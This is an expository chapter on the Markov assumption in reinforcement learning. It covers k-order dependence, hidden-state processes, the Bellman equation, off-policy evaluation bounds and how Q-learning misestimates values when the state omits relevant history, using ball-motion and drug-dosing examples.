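# The Markov assumption in reinforcement learning, and what goes wrong when dependence is longer than one step

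## What does the Markov assumption say, and what is the order of dependence?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each time step, the program receives an observation and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward and the next observation. In an intensive care unit, the observation could be one hour of a patient's measurements, the action a dose of a drug, and the reward a score for the patient's condition. The aim is to maximize the total reward over the whole run, even if that means a lower score in the next hour.

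Most standard reinforcement learning methods rest on the Markov assumption, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. The assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. Whether this is true in a particular case depends largely on what the description of the present situation includes, so the exact statement needs a few definitions first.

An *observation*, written $o_t$, is what the instruments record at time step $t$. The *history*, $h_t$, is all the observations, actions and rewards up to the present step. The *state*, $s_t$, is the description of the situation that the learning algorithm receives. It may be just the latest observation or some summary of the history. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *memoryless* policy uses only the latest observation.

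Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, because a reward $n$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that $\gamma$ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or simply as a trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking that action in that state and then following a given policy.

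### First-order and k-order dependence

With $a_t$ for the current action and $r_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows it, the first-order Markov assumption is

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of the next state and reward given the entire history, and the right side is their probability given only the current state and action. The Markov assumption is that the two are always equal. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of sequential decisions in which this assumption holds.

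Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat the Markov assumption as a "restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". The state has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) use checkers as an example. The position on the board omits most of the game's history, but nothing it omits affects future moves.

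The equation also does not restrict how the action is chosen. A doctor can read the whole chart before choosing a dose without breaking the assumption, as long as the patient's response to that dose depends only on the current state. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* that, when the assumption holds, a policy that uses only the current state can do as well as any policy that uses the full history. The assumption also gives the equations for Q-values their simple recursive form.

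Now suppose the algorithm has only the raw observations to work with, and the latest one is not enough. Perhaps the last few are. A process satisfies the $k$-order version of the assumption if

$$\Pr(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, \ldots, o_{t-k+1}, a_{t-k+1}).$$

The *order* of the process is the smallest $k$ for which the last $k$ observation-action pairs make everything earlier irrelevant to what comes next. A process of order $k$ is called a *k-order MDP*. With $k = 1$, it is an ordinary MDP whose state is the latest observation. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025), a $k$-th order MDP can depend on the current step and up to $k$ steps before it, so the same process has an order one lower.

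### A moving ball

Picture a ball rolling without friction along a straight track. Once a second a camera records its position $x_t$ in metres, and the program may then give the ball a push $a_t$, measured by the change in speed it causes. Over the next second the ball covers the same distance as in the second before, plus whatever the push adds:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + (x_t - x_{t-1}) + a_t.$$

Suppose a ball is at 10 metres and gets no push. If it was at 8 metres a second ago, it will be at 12 a second from now, but if it was at 12, it will be at 8. The current position is not enough to tell these cases apart, so the sequence of positions is not first-order. The order is two, because the last two positions determine the ball's velocity and a third reading, from two seconds ago, adds nothing.

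Now record the velocity as well, $v_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$. The equations become

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t + a_t,$$

and nothing on the right-hand sides is older than the present step. The order has dropped to one. The ball and the track are exactly as they were, and only the description has changed.

In video games too, a single observation can leave out something that matters. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point out that one screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The Atari-playing system they discuss therefore used the last four screens as input. Its developers had tested it on 49 games, and Hausknecht and Stone could not identify one in which four screens left out something that mattered. This is a judgement from looking at the games, not a proof, but it suggests that many Atari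 games have an order of dependence of four or less.

Delay also raises the order of dependence. If a command takes effect $d$ steps after the program issues it, the next observation can depend on the current observation and on the command from $d$ steps ago, which makes the order $d + 1$. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual repair, which is to combine the last observed state with the list of actions whose outcomes have not yet appeared, so that the process is an ordinary MDP again.

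A single old event can make the order high. In the T-maze, a standard memory test, the program sees a coloured cue at the start, moves down a grey corridor, and at the far end has to turn in the direction that matches the cue. Nangue Tasse and colleagues put the order at $L + 2$ for a corridor of length $L$ when the program moves forward at every step, even though only the cue and the junction matter for the decision. The order measures how far back the relevant past reaches, so it can be large even when little of that past is relevant. In a version of the maze where the program controls its own movement, it can stay in the corridor for any number of steps before the turn, so no finite order covers every policy.

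### Hidden states

Processes without a finite order are common, and the usual cause is a variable that never shows up fully in the observations. In a *hidden-state process*, which the literature calls a partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP, a hidden state $z_t$ drives everything. The hidden state itself is first-order: the next one depends only on the current one and the action. But the program sees only observations that reflect $z_t$ partially or with error. The severity of an infection might be the hidden state, with temperature and blood pressure as the observations. (The hidden state is therefore not a "state" in the sense above, since the algorithm never receives it.)

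Why should an old observation still be informative once a newer one is in hand? Shi and colleagues answer with a diagram of causes, in which one can trace a path from an old observation to a new one:

$$o_{t-1} \leftarrow z_{t-1} \rightarrow z_t \rightarrow z_{t+1} \rightarrow o_{t+1}.$$

The hidden state $z_{t-1}$ produced the old observation $o_{t-1}$, so $o_{t-1}$ is evidence about $z_{t-1}$. That state influenced $z_t$, which influenced $z_{t+1}$, which produced the new observation $o_{t+1}$. The current observation $o_t$ is on a side branch from $z_t$, outside this path. Knowing $o_t$ narrows down $z_t but normally does not determine it, and $o_{t-1}$ can reduce the remaining uncertainty. For example, a patient whose temperature is normal after a night of fever is more likely to have a fever in the next hour than one whose temperature has been normal all week.

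Shi and colleagues conclude that the Markov assumption fails however many past measurements the state includes. Given the last $k$ observations, a path through the hidden states still connects earlier observations to later ones, so the observation just before those $k$ still carries some information about what comes next. Their argument assumes faithfulness, which means roughly that wherever the diagram allows a dependence, the dependence exists rather than cancelling out.

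That condition fails for the ball on the track. A single camera reading doesn't show the ball's velocity, but two exact readings determine it completely, so a third adds no information about it. A process with a hidden state can therefore have a finite order if a fixed number of observations always determines whatever matters about that state.

This exception disappears if the camera is slightly blurred. Suppose each reading of a ball that nobody pushes has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The best straight-line forecast from two readings then typically misses the ball's next position by 2.2 centimetres. The typical error falls to 1.5 centimetres with three readings, about 1.0 with five and 0.7 with ten. Each further reading helps a little less than the one before, but the older ones never become irrelevant. Adding a noisy velocity reading to the record would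 improve the forecasts, but older readings would still help.

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that observations may not be first-order even when the underlying dynamics are, and that, strictly speaking, even independent sensor noise is enough to cause this. But Mysore also found that a score for how much earlier observations improve prediction stayed near zero when the noise was independent from step to step, so a violation can exist in principle and still be too small to notice.

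Even very simple hidden mechanisms can have infinite order. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) lists the Even Process among the canonical examples. It has two hidden states and emits zeros and ones, and the ones always come in unbroken runs of even length. After a zero and three ones, the next symbol must be a one, but after a zero and four ones it may be either. Predicting the next symbol therefore requires knowing whether the current run of ones is odd or even so far, which means looking back to the last zero, and that zero can be arbitrarily far back.

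In *The Many Roads to Synchrony*, James, Mahoney and colleagues (2010) enumerated 1,132,613 processes with six hidden states and two output symbols, and found that 98% had infinite order. These are abstract processes without actions, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to patients or robots. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat finite order as the normal case when something is hidden.

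An infinite order often matters less than it sounds, because a finite window can be a good approximation even though it is never exact. In the version of the Even Process where a zero and a new pair of ones are equally likely after each completed pair, a window of ten symbols fails to reveal the position in the run of ones only when all ten symbols are ones. This happens with probability 1/32, and the probability falls to 1/1,024 for a window of twenty. James and colleagues stress that an observer of such processes typically homes in on the hidden state exponentially fast. The quality of the approximation depends on how quickly the influence of old observations fades, which cannot be inferred from the order alone.

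### Rules that change over time

These failures are often confused with a failure of stationarity, which Kaelbling and colleagues state as a separate assumption that the probabilities of transitions and rewards do not change over time. The equations above compare what one can predict with and without the earlier history, and they do not require the probabilities to stay constant. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (Ye, Zhu and Zhu, 2024) also lists the $k$-order assumption and the constancy of the rules as separate conditions.

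The Markov assumption and the assumption that the rules stay fixed can each fail without the other. If someone gradually tilts the track according to a fixed timetable, the ball's position and velocity still make its earlier path irrelevant, but the rule that turns them into the next position keeps changing. The remedy is to add the time to the state rather than a longer history. The two problems overlap when the rules change at unknown moments, because the current rules are then in effect a hidden state, and old observations help to identify them. Apart from that overlap, the chapters that follow assume that the rules stay fixed.

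### Stacking the last k steps

When the order is finite, there is a mechanical way to get back to a first-order process. Define the *stacked state* as the last $k$ observations and the actions between them:

$$s_t = (o_{t-k+1}, a_{t-k+1}, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

One step later, the stacked state drops its oldest observation and action and gains $a_t$ and $o_{t+1}$. Everything in the new state except $o_{t+1}$ comes from the old stacked state or is the current action $a_t$. In a process of order $k$, the probabilities of $o_{t+1}$ and of the reward depend only on the last $k$ observations and actions, all of which are in the old stacked state or are $a_t$ itself, so the stacked process satisfies the first-order assumption. For the ball, stacking two steps gives the algorithm two positions and the push between them, so it can work out the velocity by subtraction.

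*Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) applies this equivalence to records from Kilkari, a mobile-phone health programme for mothers. It models participants' behaviour as a process of order $h$, which is a first-order process on an expanded state. The log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the recorded sequences, improves by up to 15% at order six. This improvement calls for some caution, because a model with a longer memory has more parameters to adjust and tends to fit the records it was built from better in any case.

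*Tractable Model for Tunable Non-Markovian Dynamics* (2025) notes that any finite-order process can be mapped onto a first-order one with many more states, but that the mapping fails when the dependence reaches arbitrarily far into the past. Two stacked positions are exactly enough for the ball with the sharp camera, while a stack of any length is only an approximation with the blurred camera.

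## What does the first-order assumption do for the Bellman equation?

The Bellman equation splits the value of a situation into the reward for the next step and the discounted value of wherever that step leads. Although textbooks usually introduce the equation together with the Markov decision process, this split works for any process, as long as "situation" means the entire history so far. The Markov assumption makes the equation small enough to solve and lets a program learn the solution from a realistic amount of data.

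### The equation over full histories

Suppose a program with history $h_t$ takes action $a_t$ and then follows a policy $\pi$, which may consult the whole history. Write $G_t$ for the discounted sum of rewards from then on:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \ldots = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

The second equality is plain arithmetic, because everything after the first reward has a common factor of $\gamma$. The Q-value of the action is the average of $G_t$ given $h_t$ and $a_t$. One way to work out that average is to take each possible next step, average over everything that could follow it, and then average over the next steps. This gives

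$$Q^\pi(h_t, a_t) = \sum_{o,\,r} \Pr(o, r \mid h_t, a_t)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(h_{t+1})\,\bigr].$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the previous history with $a_t$, $r$ and $o$ appended. The value of a history, $V^\pi(h)$, is the average of $Q^\pi(h,a)$ over the actions the policy might choose. For an optimal policy, the value is the largest of these Q-values.

Old observations can still matter in this derivation. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives the same equations without assuming anything about the environment. Suppose the program earns a reward of 1 whenever the ball on the track is at 12 metres. When the ball is at 10 metres and isn't pushed, the program earns the reward a second later if the ball was previously at 8 metres, but not if it was at 12. The history equation gives these two histories separate values, so both values are correct.

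*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives a general account of when such a recursion holds. The recursion requires a running summary of the history that suffices to predict the next step, a total reward that breaks up into step-by-step pieces, and a way of averaging over uncertainty that respects this break-up. Ordinary expectations respect it, but many other ways of weighing risk do not. A summary that predicts the next step always exists, because the full history is one, and the Markov property is the special case in which the current state is such a summary. The condition on rewards is easy to overlook. If a hospital awards a bonus for a stay without any ventilation, the state must record whether ventilation has already happened, even if that fact has no effect on the patient's future condition.

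The history equation never forms a closed system, because its right-hand side always contains a history one step longer than the one on the left. A run also never returns to a history it has already had. As Hutter points out, this rules out any learning method that counts how often the program visits each history.

### Where the assumption enters

Now let the state be some function of the history, $s = \phi(h)$, such as the latest observation or the last two. Let the policy look only at the state. The state version of the Bellman equation, in small letters to keep it apart from the history version, is

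$$q(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} \Pr(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $v(s)$ is the average of $q(s,a)$ over the policy's actions. Does the solution of this equation agree with the true Q-value of every history that $\phi$ turns into $s$?

Hutter's proof that it does starts by letting $\delta$ be the largest disagreement anywhere, that is, the largest gap between $q(s,a)$ and $Q(h,a)$ over all actions and all histories $h$ with state $s$. For any such history,

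$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(h,a) &= \sum_{o,\,r} \Pr(o, r \mid h, a)\,[\,r + \gamma V(h')\,] && \text{(history equation)}\\
&= \sum_{s',\,r} \Pr(s', r \mid h, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,] \pm \gamma\delta && \text{(group by next state)}\\
&= \sum_{s',\,r} \Pr(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,] \pm \gamma\delta && \text{(Markov assumption)}\\
&= q(s,a) \pm \gamma\delta. && \text{(state equation)}
\end{aligned}
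$$

The grouping step sums over the next observations that lead to the same next state and replaces $V(h')$ with $v(s')$. That replacement is wrong by at most the largest disagreement, $\delta$, which the discount factor shrinks to $\gamma\delta$. The next step conditions on $s$ instead of $h$, and this is the only place where the proof uses the Markov assumption. So $\delta$ is no larger than $\gamma\delta$, and since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $\delta$ must be zero.

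For the ball, the marked step fails if the state is the position alone, because no single probability of the next position, given a current position of 10 metres and no push, can be right both for a ball coming from 8 metres and for one coming from 12. The step is valid if the state includes the velocity. A program that has only the positions can still estimate an average probability from its data and use it to solve the state equation, but the derivation no longer guarantees that the solution is the value of anything. The next chapter explains what the solution is.

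The assumption is also slightly stronger than the equation needs. Most of Hutter's paper is about non-Markov states that still give the right values, which can happen when all histories that share a state also share their Q-values.

### Twenty Q-values instead of a hundred trillion histories

Suppose a process has 10 possible observations and 2 actions, and the observations determine the rewards, so the rewards don't add to the number of possible histories. A ten-step history consists of a first observation followed by ten action-observation pairs. There are $10 \times 20^{10}$ such histories, or about $10^{14}$, and each additional step multiplies the number by 20. If the latest observation is a Markov state, there are only $10 \times 2 = 20$ state-action pairs. A million recorded runs would cover at most one in 100 million of the ten-step histories, but would probably contain each of the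 20 pairs many thousands of times.

The state equation is also closed, because the same ten states appear on both sides. For a fixed policy, it is a system of 20 linear equations in 20 unknowns. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) show in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* that such a system has exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is less than 1, so a computer can find the Q-values by inverting a matrix.

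These 20 numbers apply at every time step, which requires fixed rules and no deadline as well as the Markov assumption. If the task ends after $H$ steps, the value of a state depends on how many steps remain, and an action whose reward arrives five hours later is worthless with two hours left. Agarwal and colleagues give the Bellman equation for this case, which has a separate set of Q-values for each step and works backwards from values of zero at the end. The tables and policies then take $H$ times as much memory. Agarwal and colleagues add that in practice people usually include the time in the state instead.

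When the program looks for the best policy, the state equation contains a maximum and is no longer linear:

$$q(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} \Pr(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')\,\bigr].$$

Value iteration, the standard way to solve the Bellman equation, starts with any guess, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. This works because each round is a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. If two tables of Q-values differ by at most $d$ in every entry, their largest entries in any given state also differ by at most $d$, and so do the averages of those largest entries over the next state. The rewards are the same for both tables, so they cancel, and multiplying by $\gamma$ leaves a difference of at most $\gamma d$. The equation therefore can't have two solutions, because a round would have to bring them closer together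 while leaving both unchanged.

If rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, no Q-value can exceed 10, so a table of zeros is wrong by at most 10. Each round of updates cuts the largest error by at least a tenth, which brings it below 0.1 after 44 rounds. RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* give the work per round as roughly the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That is 200 operations here, or fewer than 9,000 over 44 rounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same accuracy takes 688 rounds because distant rewards are discounted less.

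A small error in the table can cause a larger loss when the program acts on it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if every Q-value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss can be up to 20 times the error in the table. Value iteration therefore needs 73 rounds to guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the best one, compared with 44 to bring the Q-values within 0.1 of the truth.

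The solution is unique even without the Markov assumption, although people sometimes credit the assumption with uniqueness. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) states that the optimal values over histories are the only bounded solution of the history equation, whatever the environment. The argument above explains why, since none of its steps depends on whether old observations matter. In practice, the Markov assumption reduces what the contraction has to improve from an infinite table over histories to 20 numbers.

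### Why the best policy can ignore the past

In principle, the best policy might have to depend on the whole history. In the small process above, such a policy must specify an action for each of 10 one-observation histories and 200 two-observation histories to cover just the first two decisions. There are $2^{210}$, or about $10^{63}$, ways to do this, compared with only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies that choose one fixed action for each state.

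A central theorem about Markov decision processes is that the search can stop at the 1,024. Suppose that:

- the first-order Markov assumption holds for the state, and the program observes the state;
- the probabilities of transitions and rewards stay fixed over time;
- there are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards stay within some fixed limits;
- the aim is the highest expected discounted sum of rewards over an unlimited future, with $\gamma$ less than 1.

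Then there is a policy that depends only on the current state, applies the same rule at every step and never randomizes. From every starting state, its value is at least as high as that of any other policy, including policies that use the full history, change over time or choose at random. One can find such a policy by solving the Bellman equation with the maximum in it and picking an action with the highest Q-value in each state.

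Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Agarwal and colleagues allow countably infinitely many states, and Shi and colleagues prove a version for continuous states. With infinitely many actions, though, there may be no best one. RL Theory gives the example of a reward of $1 - 1/a$ for choosing the number $a$, where a larger number always earns slightly more. With a deadline, the best policy may also have to depend on the time, as the last section's argument about remaining steps suggests.

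Under the Markov assumption, a program that knows its current state cannot do better by also remembering how it got there. Suppose a doctor treats two patients in the same state differently because their histories differ. Under the assumption, both patients would respond the same way, on average, to any given plan of treatment, so the doctor could give both of them whichever plan is better. Agarwal and colleagues use this idea to prove that the best achievable value from a state is the same however the program got there. They then show that choosing the best action one step at a time achieves that value.

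RL Theory proves the theorem differently, by counting how often a policy uses each action in each state, with later uses discounted. The expected discounted reward depends only on these counts, and for any policy and any starting state, some policy without memory has the same counts. Suppose a patient's condition stays the same under either of two drugs, and a doctor alternates between them, starting with drug A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, drug A gets about 52.6% of the discounted uses. A doctor who remembers nothing and picks drug A with probability 52.6% each time would do as well on average. In general the matching policy depends on the starting state, so a single one may not reproduce the original policy's values from every state. This doesn't affect the theorem, which only requires a policy without memory to match or beat the *best* value in each state.

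Shi and colleagues show that if the process has order $k$, the theorem still holds with the stacked state in place of the latest observation. They also warn that when the Markov assumption fails for the state in use, every policy based on that state alone may do worse than the best policy. In the T-maze, for instance, a program with no memory can't do better than guessing at the junction when both cues are equally likely.

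### Learning from single transitions

Because the state equation involves only one step at a time, it also helps a program that doesn't have the probabilities and must learn from experience. The equation depends on the process only through $\Pr(s', r \mid s, a)$, and a single *transition*, a record of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, is a sample from those probabilities.

Under the first-order assumption, we can pool transitions from the same state and action across patients, whatever happened to each patient earlier. If the transition rules also stay fixed over time, we can pool across hours too. A thousand patients with 48 recorded transitions each provide 48,000 transitions, or an average of 2,400 for each of the 20 state-action pairs. If we used full histories instead of states, most cases in the same records would occur only once.

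Temporal-difference learning makes direct use of this. In its best-known form, Q-learning, the program updates its table after each transition by

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\,\bigr],$$

where the step size $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. The bracket is the difference between what the transition suggests the Q-value should be and what the table currently has. The program doesn't have to wait for the end of the run to find out how things turned out, because it uses its own estimate for the next state as a stand-in for the rest of the future.

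This also lets the program combine parts of different runs. Suppose one patient went from severe to moderate illness on a high dose, and another went from moderate illness to recovery on a low dose. The program can then estimate the value of a high dose followed by a low dose, even if no patient in the records had that sequence. The estimate is legitimate if a moderately ill patient who has just had a high dose responds like any other moderately ill patient. Without records of the full sequence, the program relies on the Markov assumption for this.

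### How much data the assumption saves

Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from data gathered under another, shows how much data the first-order assumption can save. Suppose each run has 20 decisions between two actions, and the behaviour policy, which produced the records, flips a fair coin every time. The *target policy*, which is being evaluated, always prescribes a definite action. A recorded run agrees with it at all 20 decisions with probability $1/2^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576. A million recorded runs would contain about one such run on average, with a 39% chance of containing none.

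The classic method for this problem, importance sampling, corrects for the mismatch with weights. It multiplies each reward by the *cumulative density ratio*,

$$\lambda_t = \prod_{j=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{behaviour}}(a_j \mid h_j)},$$

which compares how likely the two policies were to choose all the actions up to that point. In the coin-flip example, every decision that agrees with the target policy doubles the weight and a single disagreement makes it zero for good. The final reward of a run therefore has a weight of either 1,048,576 or nothing. The weighted average is right in the long run, but in any realistic dataset it depends on a handful of runs with enormous weights.

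With a Markov state there is no need to match the whole sequence. If the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, all that matters is how often each state-action pair comes up at step $t$ under the two policies. This is the *marginal density ratio*,

$$\mu_t(s,a) = \frac{\Pr_{\text{target}}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)}{\Pr_{\text{behaviour}}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)}.$$

If both policies lead to each state equally often, the marginal ratio is 2 when the action agrees with the target policy and 0 when it doesn't, however many decisions came before. About half of the runs now contribute at every step. The marginal ratio is the average of the cumulative ratio over all recorded histories that lead to the same state and action, and this averaging removes the extreme weights.

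Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the smallest error that any well-behaved method can achieve. Their result is an *efficiency bound*: with a large number $n$ of independent runs, the average squared error can't be lower than about the bound divided by $n$. For decisions $t = 0$ to $T$ and undiscounted rewards, the bounds are

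$$
\begin{aligned}
B_{\text{history}} &= \operatorname{Var}[V_0(h_0)] + \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda_t^2 \operatorname{Var}(r_{t+1} + V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t)\bigr],\\
B_{\text{Markov}} &= \operatorname{Var}[V_0(s_0)] + \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_t^2 \operatorname{Var}(r_{t+1} + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t)\bigr],
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the recorded data and the values $V$ are those of the target policy. The two formulas have the same form, with the cumulative ratio in one and the marginal ratio in the other.

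If no single decision has a ratio above $C$, the history bound can grow as fast as $C^{T+1}$ times the square of the number of decisions. Kallus and Uehara also show that exponential growth is unavoidable if the two policies don't become more and more alike and the outcomes keep some randomness. The Markov bound grows no faster than the square of the number of decisions if the marginal ratios stay below a fixed limit.

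In the coin-flip example, suppose that both policies lead to each state equally often, that each reward has random noise with a variance of 1, and that expected future rewards are the same in every state. The history bound is then 2,097,150 and the Markov bound is 40. Estimating the total reward with a typical error of 0.1 would take about 210 million runs without the Markov assumption and 4,000 with it.

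A method gets the saving only if it relies on the Markov assumption. A method built to work for non-Markov processes as well still faces the larger bound, even when the process is Markov. Redefining the state as the entire history makes any process Markov but doesn't bring the saving, because, as Kallus and Uehara point out, the marginal ratio then equals the cumulative ratio and the exponential bound comes back. The saving depends on many histories leading to the same state, so that their data can be combined.

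The condition on the marginal ratios matters for the same reason. If the target policy often takes patients into a state that the doctors' choices almost never led to, the ratio for that state is huge, and the Markov assumption can't make up for the missing data.

Kallus and Uehara's method, double reinforcement learning, combines estimated Q-values with estimated marginal ratios. Its result converges to the right answer if either set of estimates does, and it reaches the Markov bound if the errors in both shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the amount of data. This helps if one set of estimates is poor, but not if the state leaves out something important, because both sets use the same state. A later chapter covers how much this matters for treatment policies.

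### What fixed rules add

The bounds above treat each run as one unit of data because they allow the rules to differ from one time step to the next. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) ask what changes if the rules stay fixed. Their setting also differs in that rewards are discounted and there is no deadline.

Without either assumption, there may be no well-behaved evaluation method whose error shrinks at the usual rate as the number of runs grows. In an endless version of the coin-flip example, with equally noisy outcomes at every step, the terms in the history bound are proportional to $(2\gamma^2)^t$. Their sum is finite only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.71, and with $\gamma = 0.7$ a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 3% of an immediate one. At the more common value of 0.9, the bound is infinite and no well-behaved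 method achieves the usual rate. That rate is possible only if the target policy is close to the behaviour policy or later rewards count for very little.

When the state is Markov but the rules change over time, whether the bound is finite depends on the marginal ratios. Kallus and Uehara note that the bound is infinite only in rather contrived examples. The squared error still shrinks only as the number of runs $N$ grows, however long each run is.

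If the rules are fixed as well, the squared error can shrink with the total number of transitions, $N \times T$ for runs of length $T$. A hundred runs of a thousand steps then count as 100,000 pieces of data rather than 100. The new bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w(s)^2\, \eta(s,a)^2\, \bigl(r + \gamma v(s') - q(s,a)\bigr)^2\,\bigr].$$

The ratio $w(s)$ is how often the target policy visits a state, with later visits discounted, divided by how often the state appears in the data. The ratio $\eta(s,a)$ compares the two policies' probabilities for a single action. The last bracket is the kind of difference that temporal-difference learning uses for its updates. Everything in the formula refers to one transition, so ratios are not multiplied across time steps.

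In this setting, even a single run can be enough if it is long and the process *mixes*, meaning that the influence of its starting state gradually fades and it keeps returning to the full range of states. A year of glucose monitoring from one person with diabetes might come close to this. Four days of data from one intensive care patient do not, so there the benefit has to come from combining many short stays.

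## What do learning algorithms compute when the true order is longer than one?

Q-learning does not test whether the Markov assumption holds. If the state leaves out something that matters, the algorithm still runs, and with a fixed behaviour policy it usually converges. It then converges to the correct Q-values of a different process, whose rewards and transitions are averages over the recorded data. The best policy for that process can be a terrible policy for the real one.

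### Treat or wait

Suppose a doctor decides every hour whether to give a patient a drug. The only recorded measurement never changes, so there is just one observation. Waiting earns a reward of 0. Treating earns +1 if the doctor waited the hour before and −2 if the doctor treated then, because two doses in a row are toxic. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward depends only on the current and previous actions, so the process has order two.

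The records come from doctors who treat with probability $p$ each hour, at random. An analyst takes the measurement as the state, which gives a table with one state and two Q-values. In these records a fraction $1-p$ of the treatments follow a wait and a fraction $p$ follow another treatment, so the average reward of a treatment is

$$(1-p)\times 1 + p\times(-2) = 1-3p.$$

Since the state never changes, both actions lead to the same next state, with value $v$. Q-learning therefore settles on

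$$q(\text{treat}) = 1-3p+0.9v, \qquad q(\text{wait}) = 0.9v,$$

where $v$ is the larger of the two. Treating looks better than waiting by $1-3p$, and which action wins depends on whether the doctors treated less or more than a third of the time.

| How often the doctors treat | Average reward of a treatment | Learned policy | Predicted value | True value, starting after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
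| 5% | 0.85 | always treat | 8.5 | −17 |
| 20% | 0.40 | always treat | 4 | −17 |
| 50% | −0.50 | never treat | 0 | 0 |

The prediction of 4 in the middle row comes from earning 0.4 an hour forever, since $0.4/(1-0.9) = 4$. But under constant treatment, only the first dose earns +1. Each later dose follows another dose and earns −2, so the true value is $1 - 2\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + \ldots) = 1 - 18 = -17$.

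More records don't fix the error, because they only bring the estimate closer to 0.4, the true average reward of a treatment under these doctors. The error comes from applying that average to a policy that would produce a very different mix of treatments. The less often the doctors treated, the higher the predicted value of constant treatment, and with doctors who treat 5% of the time, the prediction is higher than any policy can achieve.

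### Adding the previous action

Now let the state include the previous action. The process becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with two states, and the best policy is to alternate. Starting after a wait, alternating earns 1 now, 0 in the next hour, and then the same again, so its value solves $V = 1 + 0.81V$ and is $1/0.19 = 5.26$. Starting after a treatment, the doctor has to wait an hour first, which makes the value $0.9 \times 5.26 = 4.74$. The four optimal Q-values are:

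| Previous action | Treat now | Wait now |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| treat | 2.26 | 4.74 |

These values no longer depend on $p$. With enough data, records from doctors who treat half the time and from doctors who treat a fifth of the time lead to the same table. When $p = 0.2$, one treatment directly follows another in only 4% of hours, so the entry for that case takes longer to learn, but it converges to the same value.

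### Two estimates that should agree

Without using the Bellman equation, the analyst could also add up the discounted rewards that actually followed each hour, then average these sums separately for the hours in which the doctors treated and those in which they waited. The two averages estimate the value of each action when the doctors go on as usual afterwards. Temporal-difference learning can estimate the same two values from single transitions, and if the state is Markov, the two methods agree, apart from chance.

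With $p = 0.2$, the two methods rank the actions differently, although both put the overall value of the doctors' policy at 0.8. Temporal-difference learning gives 1.12 for treating and 0.72 for waiting, so treating looks better by 0.4. Averaging the observed rewards gives 0.69 for treating and 0.83 for waiting, so waiting looks better by 0.14.

The difference comes from the next hour. After a wait, the doctors' expected reward in the next hour is $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. After a treatment, it is $0.2 \times (-2) = -0.4$. Treating lowers the next hour's expected reward by 0.6, or 0.54 after discounting, which turns an advantage of 0.4 into a disadvantage of 0.14. The observed rewards include this reduction, but the one-state table can't represent it because it has a single value for the next state, whatever the doctor has just done. When doctors treat at a rate between about 17.5% and 33.3%,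 the two methods lead to opposite choices of action, and such disagreements can help detect a missing piece of history.

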